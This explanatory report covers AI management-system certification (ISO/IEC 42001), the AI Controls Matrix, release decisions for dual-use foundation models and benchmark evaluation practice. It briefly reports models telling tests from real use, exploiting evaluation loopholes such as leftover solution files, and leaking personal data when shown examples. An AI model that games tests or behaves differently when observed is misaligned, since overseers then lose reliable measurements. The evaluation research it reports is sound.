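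The chatbot company now requires its chatbot to answer at least 95% of a set of test questions about refunds correctly each month. In March it scores 91%. If staff record the result, trace it to an outdated returns policy and correct the policy, the auditors will probably be satisfied. If nobody noticed the low score, the auditors will record a nonconformity. They should also record one if the company says the chatbot scores 97% every month but has kept no results. The audit depends much more on how the company responds to its test scores than on how high they are.

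The auditors will also look at how the company deals with the developer of the rented model. For an organisation that deploys somebody else's AI, the Cloud Security Alliance advises contracts with audit rights, a duty to report incidents, and terms for ending the arrangement. It expects auditors to ask first for evidence that people review the AI's decisions. The company passes, and this is what its customer can conclude:

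| Part of the business | Covered? | What the certificate tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | The company has a working method for finding and handling risks, judging by a sample |
| The 95% limit | As a record to check | The company set a limit and tests against it; a rival could get the same certificate with 80% |
| Rented model | Only the company's dealings with the supplier | Nothing about how the developer trained or tested the model |
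| Voice agent | No | Nothing |
| Job application tool | No | Nothing, though it could do individuals more harm than the chatbot |

A customer who sees only "ISO 42001 certified" on the company's website will not learn any of this. The certificate itself is more useful, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the company can't use it to label the chatbot as approved.

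Customers should ask for both the scope and the Statement of Applicability, though they may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. 365agents, which sells AI voice agents, says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that it offers the certificate and scope to anyone but the Statement only under such an agreement. Large developers' certificates need the same check. Anthropic lists its certificate on a page about its commercial products and has a separate page for its consumer products, so only the scope statement can settle which products the certificate covers.

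### A standard without a pass mark

The standard sets no minimum score for any model, so critics object that a company can hold the certificate while its model performs badly. Dhiman agrees that it sets no minimum, and says that it governs an organisation's processes and that context, contracts or the law determine which risks are unacceptable.

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue that most lists of AI risks only name the risks, when the difficult part is turning each one into a test with a measured result and a grade. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in harder testing. They illustrate the leaking of personal data with published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model. The testers put an email address into the model's input and recorded how often the model disclosed it. The model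 never did so without further prompting, but it did so 51% of the time when the input included one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% of the time when it included three.

These figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the problem with the method remains. A company that ran only the easiest test could truthfully report 0%, meet whatever limit it had set and show the auditor a tidy record. The auditor would have grounds to object, because the standard requires risk assessments to give valid results. But someone on the audit team would need to know the test was too easy, and an auditor with one year of AI experience might not.

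The argument for certifying processes is that auditors can check them in every industry. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, presents the standard as useful to any business because it covers the whole organisation rather than the details of specific AI applications. No single test would suit a chatbot, a tool that reads X-rays and a filter for card fraud. All three need a person in charge, a record of failures and a way to correct them, and auditors have long experience of checking such things under other ISO standards. A test result would also go out of date on a certificate that lasts three years, because companies may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

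This is a good defence of the standard's design, but not of the way companies sometimes advertise their certificates. Moissinac wrote that Zendesk's customers could move faster "knowing their AI systems meet internationally recognized standards". The auditors had certified Zendesk's management of AI, but a customer could easily take Moissinac's statement to mean that somebody had tested the product.

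Product certification schemes and large customers can still set pass marks. ISO explains that a product certification scheme can include the management certificate, which avoids checking the same things twice. The scheme would then need its own tests for the product. A large customer can do much the same by writing a minimum score into its contract.

### The AI Controls Matrix

Industry groups have tried to be more specific about which controls to put in place. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body with corporate members, publishes the best-known catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas of security. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, from Virtualization Review (2026), put more weight on the accompanying material than on the controls themselves: guidelines for implementing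 and auditing them, and a questionnaire of 320 questions that a company can answer about itself or send to a supplier.

Unlike NIST's Generative AI Profile, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) offers separate guidelines for five roles: building models, running platforms that connect them, building applications, supplying cloud computing, and using AI services. The chatbot company would start with the guidelines for application providers and leave most of the work on training to its supplier.

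Thirteen of the controls are in an area called model security, which covers threats such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, compared all 247 controls with ISO/IEC 42001 and found no gap for 145 (59%), a partial gap for 97 and a full gap for five. The Alliance was assessing its own product, and the overlap is surprisingly large for a standard with only 38 controls, presumably because one broad ISO control can match several narrow ones. Bregkou recommends using the matrix as practical guidance on the way to an ISO certificate, which seems sensible. The lack of a pass mark is a problem here too, because a company could have a control against prompt injection and still have a chatbot that is vulnerable to it.

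The Alliance runs STAR for AI, an assurance scheme based on the matrix. At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire and is listed in a public registry, with no outside audit. It can add a badge from "Valid-AI-ted", an AI program that scores the answers for completeness, clarity and maturity. Because the program scores what the company has written about its controls, a well-written answer could get a higher score than the controls deserve.

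Level 2 has become stricter since it began. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify. An independent auditor had examined the management system, but software assessed the answers about security controls. Companies could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set dates for closing them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025).

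In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance issued *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, its rules for certifiers who assess the matrix as part of an ISO audit. According to *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the Alliance now offers Level 2 through ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, an accountants' report on a service company's controls. Two suppliers with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have gone through quite different checks, so a buyer needs to ask when and by which route each supplier obtained it.

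### Who pays for the texts, and who writes them

The AI Controls Matrix is free to download, but ISO (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42006, a text of about 30 pages, at 159 Swiss francs. One reseller's free preview of ISO/IEC 42001 ends in clause 6, well before the controls. Much of what people read about the standard's 38 controls therefore comes second-hand from vendors and training firms. One of these, RiskProfs, tells readers to consult the official text before an audit. The price matters much less to a company about to pay for auditors than to a small customer, charity or journalist who only wants to know what someone else's certificate means.

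The same ISO and IEC committee, SC 42, prepared both the standard for organisations and the rules for certifiers. Some of the national standards bodies that vote on its drafts have a commercial interest in the result. BSI, the British member, sells the texts and is also an accredited certifier. ANSI, the American member, ran the committee's secretariat when ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) went to its final vote, and the accreditation board that bears ANSI's name approves certifiers such as Schellman. The conflict-of-interest rules in ISO/IEC 42006 cover what certifiers do for their clients, but not a standards body's interest in selling its standard. This doesn't make the requirements bad, and certifiers know what an auditor can realistically check, but organisations that earn money from certificates helped to write the rules for what BSI's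 *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) calls "a new certification market".

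## Deciding whether a powerful model may be released

A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a model that helps people make weapons, so developers need other guidance to decide whether to release such a model at all. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in reports on their own models, and the British and US governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

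Five sources deal with the decision in some detail. The fullest American one is NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which got as far as a second draft. It covers only deliberate misuse of models that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that threaten public safety. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), or the Berkeley profile, adapts NIST's general framework for developers of the largest models. The other three are the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 technical reports on how developers can carry out their safety frameworks, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

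### A test with an awkward result

To compare the documents, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice with a dangerous biological task. It recruits 120 people with no laboratory training and gives half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone attempts a procedure on a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. In the group with the model, 24 of 60 people succeed, compared with 12 of 60 in the other group.

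The success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Allowing for chance, the true increase is probably between about 4 and 36 percentage points, so the help is measurable but its size is uncertain. With only 20 people in each group, the same percentages would give a range from 8 points worse to 48 points better. The developer could then neither show that the model helps nor rule out a very large effect.

Anthropic was one of the developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025. In its own trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with stricter protections, although it had not established that the model needed them.

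The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls such an experiment an uplift study and gives detailed advice on running one. Participants should have about the same skills as the attackers they represent, and there should be enough of them to rule out a worrying effect. Evaluators should also look closely at the best performers, because a few novices who do extremely well could matter even if the average barely changes. Laboratory studies are expensive, so a small developer can instead compare its model with one already tested in a laboratory. If the new model does much worse on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the developer might conclude that its risk is manageable.

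This shortcut works only if the scores are reliable, and they have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

### Capability thresholds and the companies' own frameworks

The developer now has a result and needs a limit to compare it with. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, explain the options in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comment on the first draft of the NIST document of the same title. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, together with the safeguards it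 needs beyond that point. For example, it might state that if novices succeed twice as often at a harmful task with the model, the developer must be able to block requests for help with that task before release.

Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but they are very hard to apply. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly *N* × *s* × *m*, where *N* is the number of people who try, *s* is the share who complete the biological work, and *m* is the share of those who also manage everything else, such as releasing the agent. The study above provides evidence only about *s*, and only for a harmless virus. If the developer's guess at *N* could be wrong by a factor of 100 and its guess at *m* by a factor of 10, its risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Schuett and colleagues therefore argue against deciding on a release by comparing risk estimates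 with risk thresholds. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which evaluators can test more reliably.

Leading companies were already working this way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the time Schuett and colleagues wrote, and another 13 developers had signalled that they would.

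The governments in Seoul let each company set its own thresholds, which differ widely. The table compares four frameworks as they stood in 2025 and applies them to the model in the example.

| Company and date | Limit for biological and chemical weapons | The model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Probably over the limit; needs strong safeguards before release |
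| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining such weapons and using them | Probably over the limit; needs stricter safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards an attack bars release; being uniquely able to enable one halts development | Probably no release until Meta has reduced the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answering one in 20 or more of a set of restricted requests | Passes if it refuses often enough |

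xAI's limit concerns refusals and not ability, so a model with dangerous knowledge can pass as long as it declines to share it. That is a reasonable thing to measure for a chatbot on a company's own website. It is a poor guide to what happens if somebody steals the model or trains the refusals out of it.

The baseline matters as much as the limit. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing its models with the tools of 2021. Meta's baseline moves, because the word "uniquely" excludes a model if a rival's model could enable the same attack. With a moving baseline, ten companies could each release a model slightly more helpful to attackers than the last, and each could truthfully report that it had added very little. A fixed baseline avoids this, but after a few years it will treat some help as dangerous even though anyone can get it for free elsewhere.

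### What each document would have the developer do

The table compares the five documents. An API, in the last column, is an online service that lets customers use a model without getting a copy of it.

| Document | What triggers action | Who decides | Evidence needed | If the risk is too high | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | A capability that could aid misuse, expected or measured | Developer | Capability tests, uplift studies, attacks on the safeguards | Modify or delay the release | Consider an API first |
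| Partnership on AI guidance | The type of model and type of release | Developer | Internal and outside evaluations | No set limit; restrict access | Restricted access first for frontier models |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Thresholds in a company's own framework | Each company | Capability assessments | Follow the company's framework | Left to each company |
| Berkeley profile | Each major stage of development or deployment | Developer | Adversarial testing for dangerous capabilities | Stop until the risk is manageable | Staged release among the controls |
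| EU code, safety chapter | A model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Evaluations, usually with independent outside evaluators | Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model | Same duties, with one security exemption |

Under NIST AI 800-1, the developer describes who might misuse the model, perhaps a lone attacker with little expertise, and how much the model adds to what that person could already do. A trained virologist may need no help, so the model's effect can vary greatly between attackers. The developer also considers the remaining barriers. A model cannot supply a laboratory or dangerous materials, though it may suggest substitutes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also mentions motivation, since help with each step could make an attack look feasible to someone who would not otherwise have tried. The institute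 suggests that uplift studies record changes in participants' confidence as well as their success.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes the main safeguards in use. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model further, monitor how customers use it, and control who gets access. Under the NIST draft, the developer has a team try to get past its safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it decides whether to modify or delay the release. It might, for example, offer the model only to vetted laboratories.

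The developer does all this according to its own risk tolerance. Government agencies may supply information about likely attackers, but nobody in government approves the release. One company could therefore withhold the model in the example while another released it with a filter, and both could claim to have followed the draft.

The Berkeley profile is firmer about stopping development and deployment. Barrett and colleagues expect developers, at a minimum, to set thresholds "to prevent unacceptable risks" and check them in go/no-go decisions at each major stage, including large investments in development. They also repeat the NIST AI RMF's statement that where risks are unacceptable "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner". Under the profile, a developer whose threshold was "no measurable help to novices" would have to stop if its model gave such help, but developers choose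 their own thresholds and could set a higher one.

The Partnership on AI's guidance would be less useful once an alarming result has come in. A developer picks a type of model and a type of release, and gets a list of matching practices. The list is the same whether the model raised novices' success by 20 points or by two, which makes sense for a document meant to help companies plan.

A developer using the Frontier Model Forum's reports would still have to rely on its own framework to decide whether to release a model. The reports are useful on method because the forum's members have run these tests on their own models, but the members have not agreed on a common threshold. This may be partly because a company could then fail a test its competitors had helped to write.

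The EU code requires the most of its signatories. Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which covers biological and chemical weapons. The company must define risk tiers in advance, based at least partly on what the model can do, and leave a safety margin. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report explaining why. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

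Signatories still write their own tiers, so a company could set the limit at a 50% success rate and release the model in the example. But it would have to defend that limit to officials who can act under the AI Act, and none of the other four documents requires a company to answer to a regulator in this way.

### Releasing the weights

All these options narrow once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anybody can then download the model and run it privately. Schuett and colleagues note that users can remove the safety measures, and that the developer can neither take the model back nor keep it from particular people. They also list benefits, including new research, outside scrutiny and less concentration of control. They advise developers to assess a highly capable model more thoroughly before releasing its weights, and not to release the weights of any model more capable than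 all existing ones.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute doesn't go that far. It suggests offering a model through an API to learn about its effects before publishing the weights, and notes that the options for reversing a release are severely limited. For the model in the example, this advice alone could fail. A few months of API use without incident, with filters on and staff watching, would show that the filters work, but the danger from open weights comes from people who remove them. The developer would also need to test the model without its safeguards, which the institute separately suggests considering.

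The EU code makes no general exception for open models that carry systemic risk. However, developers do not have to secure a model against theft if a more capable model is already free to download. This exemption is sensible because there would be nothing to gain from stealing the less capable model.

### The argument over NIST AI 800-1

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024) based its guidance on risk thresholds. Practice 2.1 was to "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", with a threshold for each way an attacker might use the model. Developers were to release a model only when the risk was within their tolerance.

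Groups concerned with AI safety mostly liked this and wanted more of it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) specifically praised the thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for thresholds with specific quantities and outside review. It also asked for concrete "red lines" and a procedure for quickly withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

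They did not all agree, though. Schuett and colleagues opposed letting risk thresholds settle the release decision, and IAPS, another AI safety policy group, did not include thresholds among its six recommendations on the first draft. MIRI warned that evaluations could create a false sense of security, a concern in tension with its request for numerical limits. The two positions are compatible if the limits are strict enough to allow for inaccurate measurements, but such limits would block many harmless models.

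Other commenters thought the draft gave developers too much responsibility and gave too little weight to the circumstances in which a model is used. The AI Alliance, whose members include companies and universities that favour open development, pointed out that summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, though the technical task is the same. Because a developer cannot foresee every use, the Alliance wanted whoever is best placed to reduce each risk to be responsible for it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) similarly recommended separating predictable risks from those that depend on context, and tailoring the guidelines to both open and closed models.

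These groups also wanted the institute to count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing technology. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, complained that the draft did not apply the marginal analysis that the NTIA, another agency in the same department, had used in its report on open models. That report recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. ICLE, a law and economics centre, called the draft's approach to assessing risk overly restrictive and feared it would harm open-source development. The AI Alliance objected in particular to the advice that developers monitor a model's use and be able to withdraw access, because a developer that has published the weights can do neither.

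The argument from context is strong for most uses of a general-purpose model but much weaker for the model in the example. Very few settings make it acceptable to guide a novice through work on a dangerous virus, and the person best placed to prevent misuse of a downloaded model may be the attacker. Even someone who accepts the Alliance's principle should therefore conclude that the developer bears most of the duty for this risk, because nobody further down the chain can be relied on. The argument about marginal risk is stronger. A model that gives novices only information they could find in a library does not make an attack more likely, so withholding it would lose its benefits without reducing the risk.

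### What changed in the second draft

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts submitted comments. Among the main changes, NIST stressed marginal risk throughout, adapted the guidelines to open models and added advice for other companies in the supply chain. It also added appendices on evaluation, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. The AI Alliance announced that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations.

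NIST did not list the changes to the thresholds. In the second draft, Practice 2.1 is to "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations", and developers no longer set a threshold for each kind of attack. Under Practice 5.3 of the first draft, a developer could decide that a release should be "modified, delayed, or canceled", but under the same practice in the second draft, it can only modify or delay the release. Elsewhere in the second draft, a developer should still halt work on a model that depends on secrecy if it cannot protect the model from theft. It should also still record why it considers a release to be within its risk tolerance.

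The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft also redefined the margin of safety. In the first draft, the margin was the gap a developer left between the estimated risk and the risk it would tolerate. In the second, it is the gap between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. This new margin corrects for error in the estimate, and a developer can apply it without deciding how much risk is too much.

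The second draft also softened the advice on who should attack the safeguards in tests. The first draft advised developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent", while the second lists independence as one factor to consider when assembling a team. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, called the new draft "a marked improvement" overall, but asked for independent experts throughout the process because employees have a strong interest in the outcome.

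The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) again asked for thresholds, and added that companies should determine unacceptable levels of risk before they measure anything. Otherwise, for example, a developer that plans to launch next month and already knows that 40% of novices succeeded with its model can easily persuade itself that 50% is a sensible limit.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the close of comments on the second draft, on 15 March 2025. Both drafts cited an executive order by President Biden as part of their authority, and President Trump revoked that order five days after the second draft came out. NIST's newer draft on measuring uplift covers only part of the subject, because a developer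 also has to decide what to do about the result.

### How Anthropic changed its own rule

Company frameworks have filled much of that gap, but the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first such framework and a template for later ones. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

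Anthropic gave several reasons. The science of evaluation was less exact than it had hoped, so a model could go a long time without tests proving it either safe or dangerous. Governments had been slow to act, and the political mood had turned against regulation. The safeguards planned for the most capable models, such as protection against theft by the best-resourced states, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the world could end up less safe.

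The company replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases. It also separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, it kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

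Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, told *Time* that he saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed tripwires the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

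Anthropic's argument about competitors is coherent, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company had competitors and made the promise anyway. Much of the promise's value came from the fact that it applied even when keeping it would be difficult. The reason about impossible safeguards is better, because a company that cannot meet its own standard will be tempted to redefine it until it can, and changing the standard openly is preferable to that. OpenAI had dealt with the same problem in advance. Its 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly.

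Anthropic did not need any outside body to agree to its change, though California law required the company to publish its reasons. The EU code is harder to avoid because a signatory cannot edit it. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so it still has to define in advance which risks it will accept and hold back any model that exceeds them. It may revise those criteria but must explain the revision to the AI Office.

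## Measuring a model with benchmarks

Finding out whether a model has reached a capability threshold requires measuring what it can do, and a benchmark is usually the cheapest way to do that. Companies that buy models also rely on benchmarks, often because they lack the time or staff for anything better. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, gives guidance on running automated benchmarks, in which software marks the answers.

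NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network of institutes still cited it as an initial draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators as the main audience. NIST also hopes to help people who only read test reports, such as a company's buyers.

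### From an objective to a claim

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by the Box Commons, a group that wants safety credentials for AI agents, lists nine practices in the draft. Two are about the objective, four about the test and three about the results.

Suppose a software company wants a model to draft answers to customers' technical questions, and support staff will check each draft before sending it. Staff need six minutes to write an answer themselves and four to check a draft, and if the draft is wrong they still have to write the answer. If a share *p* of drafts is correct, the average time per question is 4 + 6(1 − *p*) minutes, so the model saves time only if *p* is above two thirds. The company finds a published benchmark of 200 technical support questions.

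In the first stage, the company writes down what it will use the result for (deciding whether to buy the model) and what ability it wants to measure (answering customers' technical questions correctly). It then picks a benchmark and documents whether the questions measure that ability directly or only indirectly (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Programming puzzles would measure it indirectly, because a model that writes good code may still misread a confused customer's email. The 200 support questions are a more direct measure, although they concern other companies' software. The company should also consider whether the questions appeared in the model's training data, known as contamination, because the model may then score higher than it would on new questions.

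According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and weaker for tasks that are subjective or changing, or that have a person in the loop. The company plans to have a person check the drafts, and a benchmark can test the drafts but not the checking. The company might therefore conclude that a benchmark is the wrong tool.

The second stage is the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists four principles for designing it: comparability, external validity (whether the result carries over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles conflict with each other. If the company gives two models the same prompt, the comparison looks fair, but the prompt may suit one model better. If it tunes a prompt for each model, it learns more about what each can do but spends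 more money. NIST lets the evaluator decide how to balance the principles.

NIST singles out internet access as an important setting, because a model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. The company also has to decide how many times to ask each question, because the same model can answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. The company then runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs.

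In the third stage, the company analyses the results, shares the details and makes what NIST calls qualified claims. It should give a margin of error for each score and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average. NIST treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. For example, the company could claim that the model answered 70% of 200 test questions correctly with a particular prompt and no internet access, but that result alone wouldn't support a claim that the model can handle 70% of the company's support requests.

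### The network's version

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in final form in July 2026. It openly builds on NIST AI 800-2. NIST hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025 and reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected much of its own work, including the AI 800-2 draft (NIST, 2026). Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

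The network wrote for third-party evaluators, the firms and institutes that test other people's models. It covers automated tests of models, using tests that already exist, and mostly tests of capability. The exclusions are long:

- building a new test, and interpreting the results
- adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail
- most of what is particular to AI agents, which use tools and take many steps on their own
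- tests that need a specialist to judge whether the work is of professional standard
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, for which NIST published its own draft in November
- open-world evaluations, a new field that the network leaves to other researchers

A client who asks an evaluator whether a model is safe for them to use needs several things on that list. The network recognises this and suggests combining automated tests with other methods.

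NIST's draft is broader than the network's. It gives practical advice on testing agents, including limits on their time and spending, and has a full stage on analysis and reporting. The network asks for standard errors or confidence intervals but otherwise covers only how to run the test properly.

Its main addition is detail on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. NIST calls this performance optimisation. An evaluator who tries thirty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the full set, and keep 20–30% unseen for the final score. The software company might use five, 145 and 50 questions.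 These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning.

The advice includes testing a model through the provider the company means to use, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example if one has compressed it to save money. The company should also test at the reasoning effort it is willing to pay for, since more effort usually raises both scores and costs.

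When an answer has no single correct wording, evaluators often have a second language model grade it against a written marking scheme. The network asks evaluators to check a sample of those grades against human judgements, and to keep the grader's records as well as those of the model under test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) add in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the grader should ideally come from a different model family, because models tend to favour output from their own.

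The network wants evaluators to read transcripts to catch models that exploit loopholes, such as solution files left in the test environment. Transcripts are less useful for detecting whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, because the model may not say so. Evaluators should report any case where it does.

Small evaluators may not be able to afford all of these steps, and the network doesn't say which to put first. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute has since suggested that evaluators start by asking which results would change what the client does next. That is a good rule for the software company. If the model gets only four of the first 20 questions right, the company has little reason to pay for the other 180.

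### Seventy per cent of which questions?

If the model does reach 70%, the company still has to work out what that score measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as the same. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that could have been included.

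The best estimate of both may be 70%, but the margins of error differ. Suppose the company asks the model each of the *n* = 200 questions *k* = 10 times, and a share *p* = 0.7 of the 2,000 answers is correct. The correlation between two runs of the same question is *ρ* = 0.5, so half of the variation in the results comes from some questions being harder than others, and half from the model answering the same question inconsistently.

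For the fixed set, the difficulty of the questions is not a source of error, because these are the very questions the company is asking about. Only the inconsistency matters, and averaging over all 2,000 answers shrinks it:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) / *nk* ) = 1.96 × √( 0.21 × 0.5 / 2,000 ) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

For questions in general, there is also the chance that the benchmark's authors happened to pick 200 easy ones. More runs do nothing about that, so the term for difficulty is divided by the number of questions alone:

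margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*] / *n* ) = 1.96 × √( 0.21 × 0.55 / 200 ) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

The factor of 1.96 gives a 95% margin. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 answers as unrelated would get 2.0 points, which is wrong for both quantities. The same formulas show where more testing helps:

| Test | Margin for these questions | Margin for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
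| 200 questions, 1 run each | 4.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 questions, 10 runs each | 1.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 questions, 100 runs each | 0.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 questions, 10 runs each | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |
| 50 questions, 10 runs each | 2.8 points | 9.4 points |

Going from ten runs to a hundred costs ten times as much and barely improves the second margin. Doubling the number of questions improves it far more. The last row shows the effect of following the network's advice to use separate sets. Only 50 unseen questions are left for the final score, so the general margin is 9.4 points. That score is still better than a precise one on questions the company used for tuning, but its wide margin is a strong reason to look for a larger benchmark.

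The distinction can affect whether one model's lead over another holds beyond the test. A rival that scored 73% on the same test would be ahead on these 200 questions, because the margin of error on the gap is about 2 points. For questions in general, the margin is about 6.6 points if question difficulty is unrelated between the two models, and smaller if the same questions are hard for both. The rival's lead could then be due to which questions were selected. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of real models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

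Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but which few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the log-odds that the model answers question *i* correctly are *a* + *d*ᵢ, where *a* is the model's ability and *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The statistician assumes that the values of *d* follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the answers. The estimate of generalized accuracy is the chance of a correct answer averaged over the whole curve, so it also covers questions that nobody has written.

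The test of this method covered 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The statistical mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which the method offers some ways to check.

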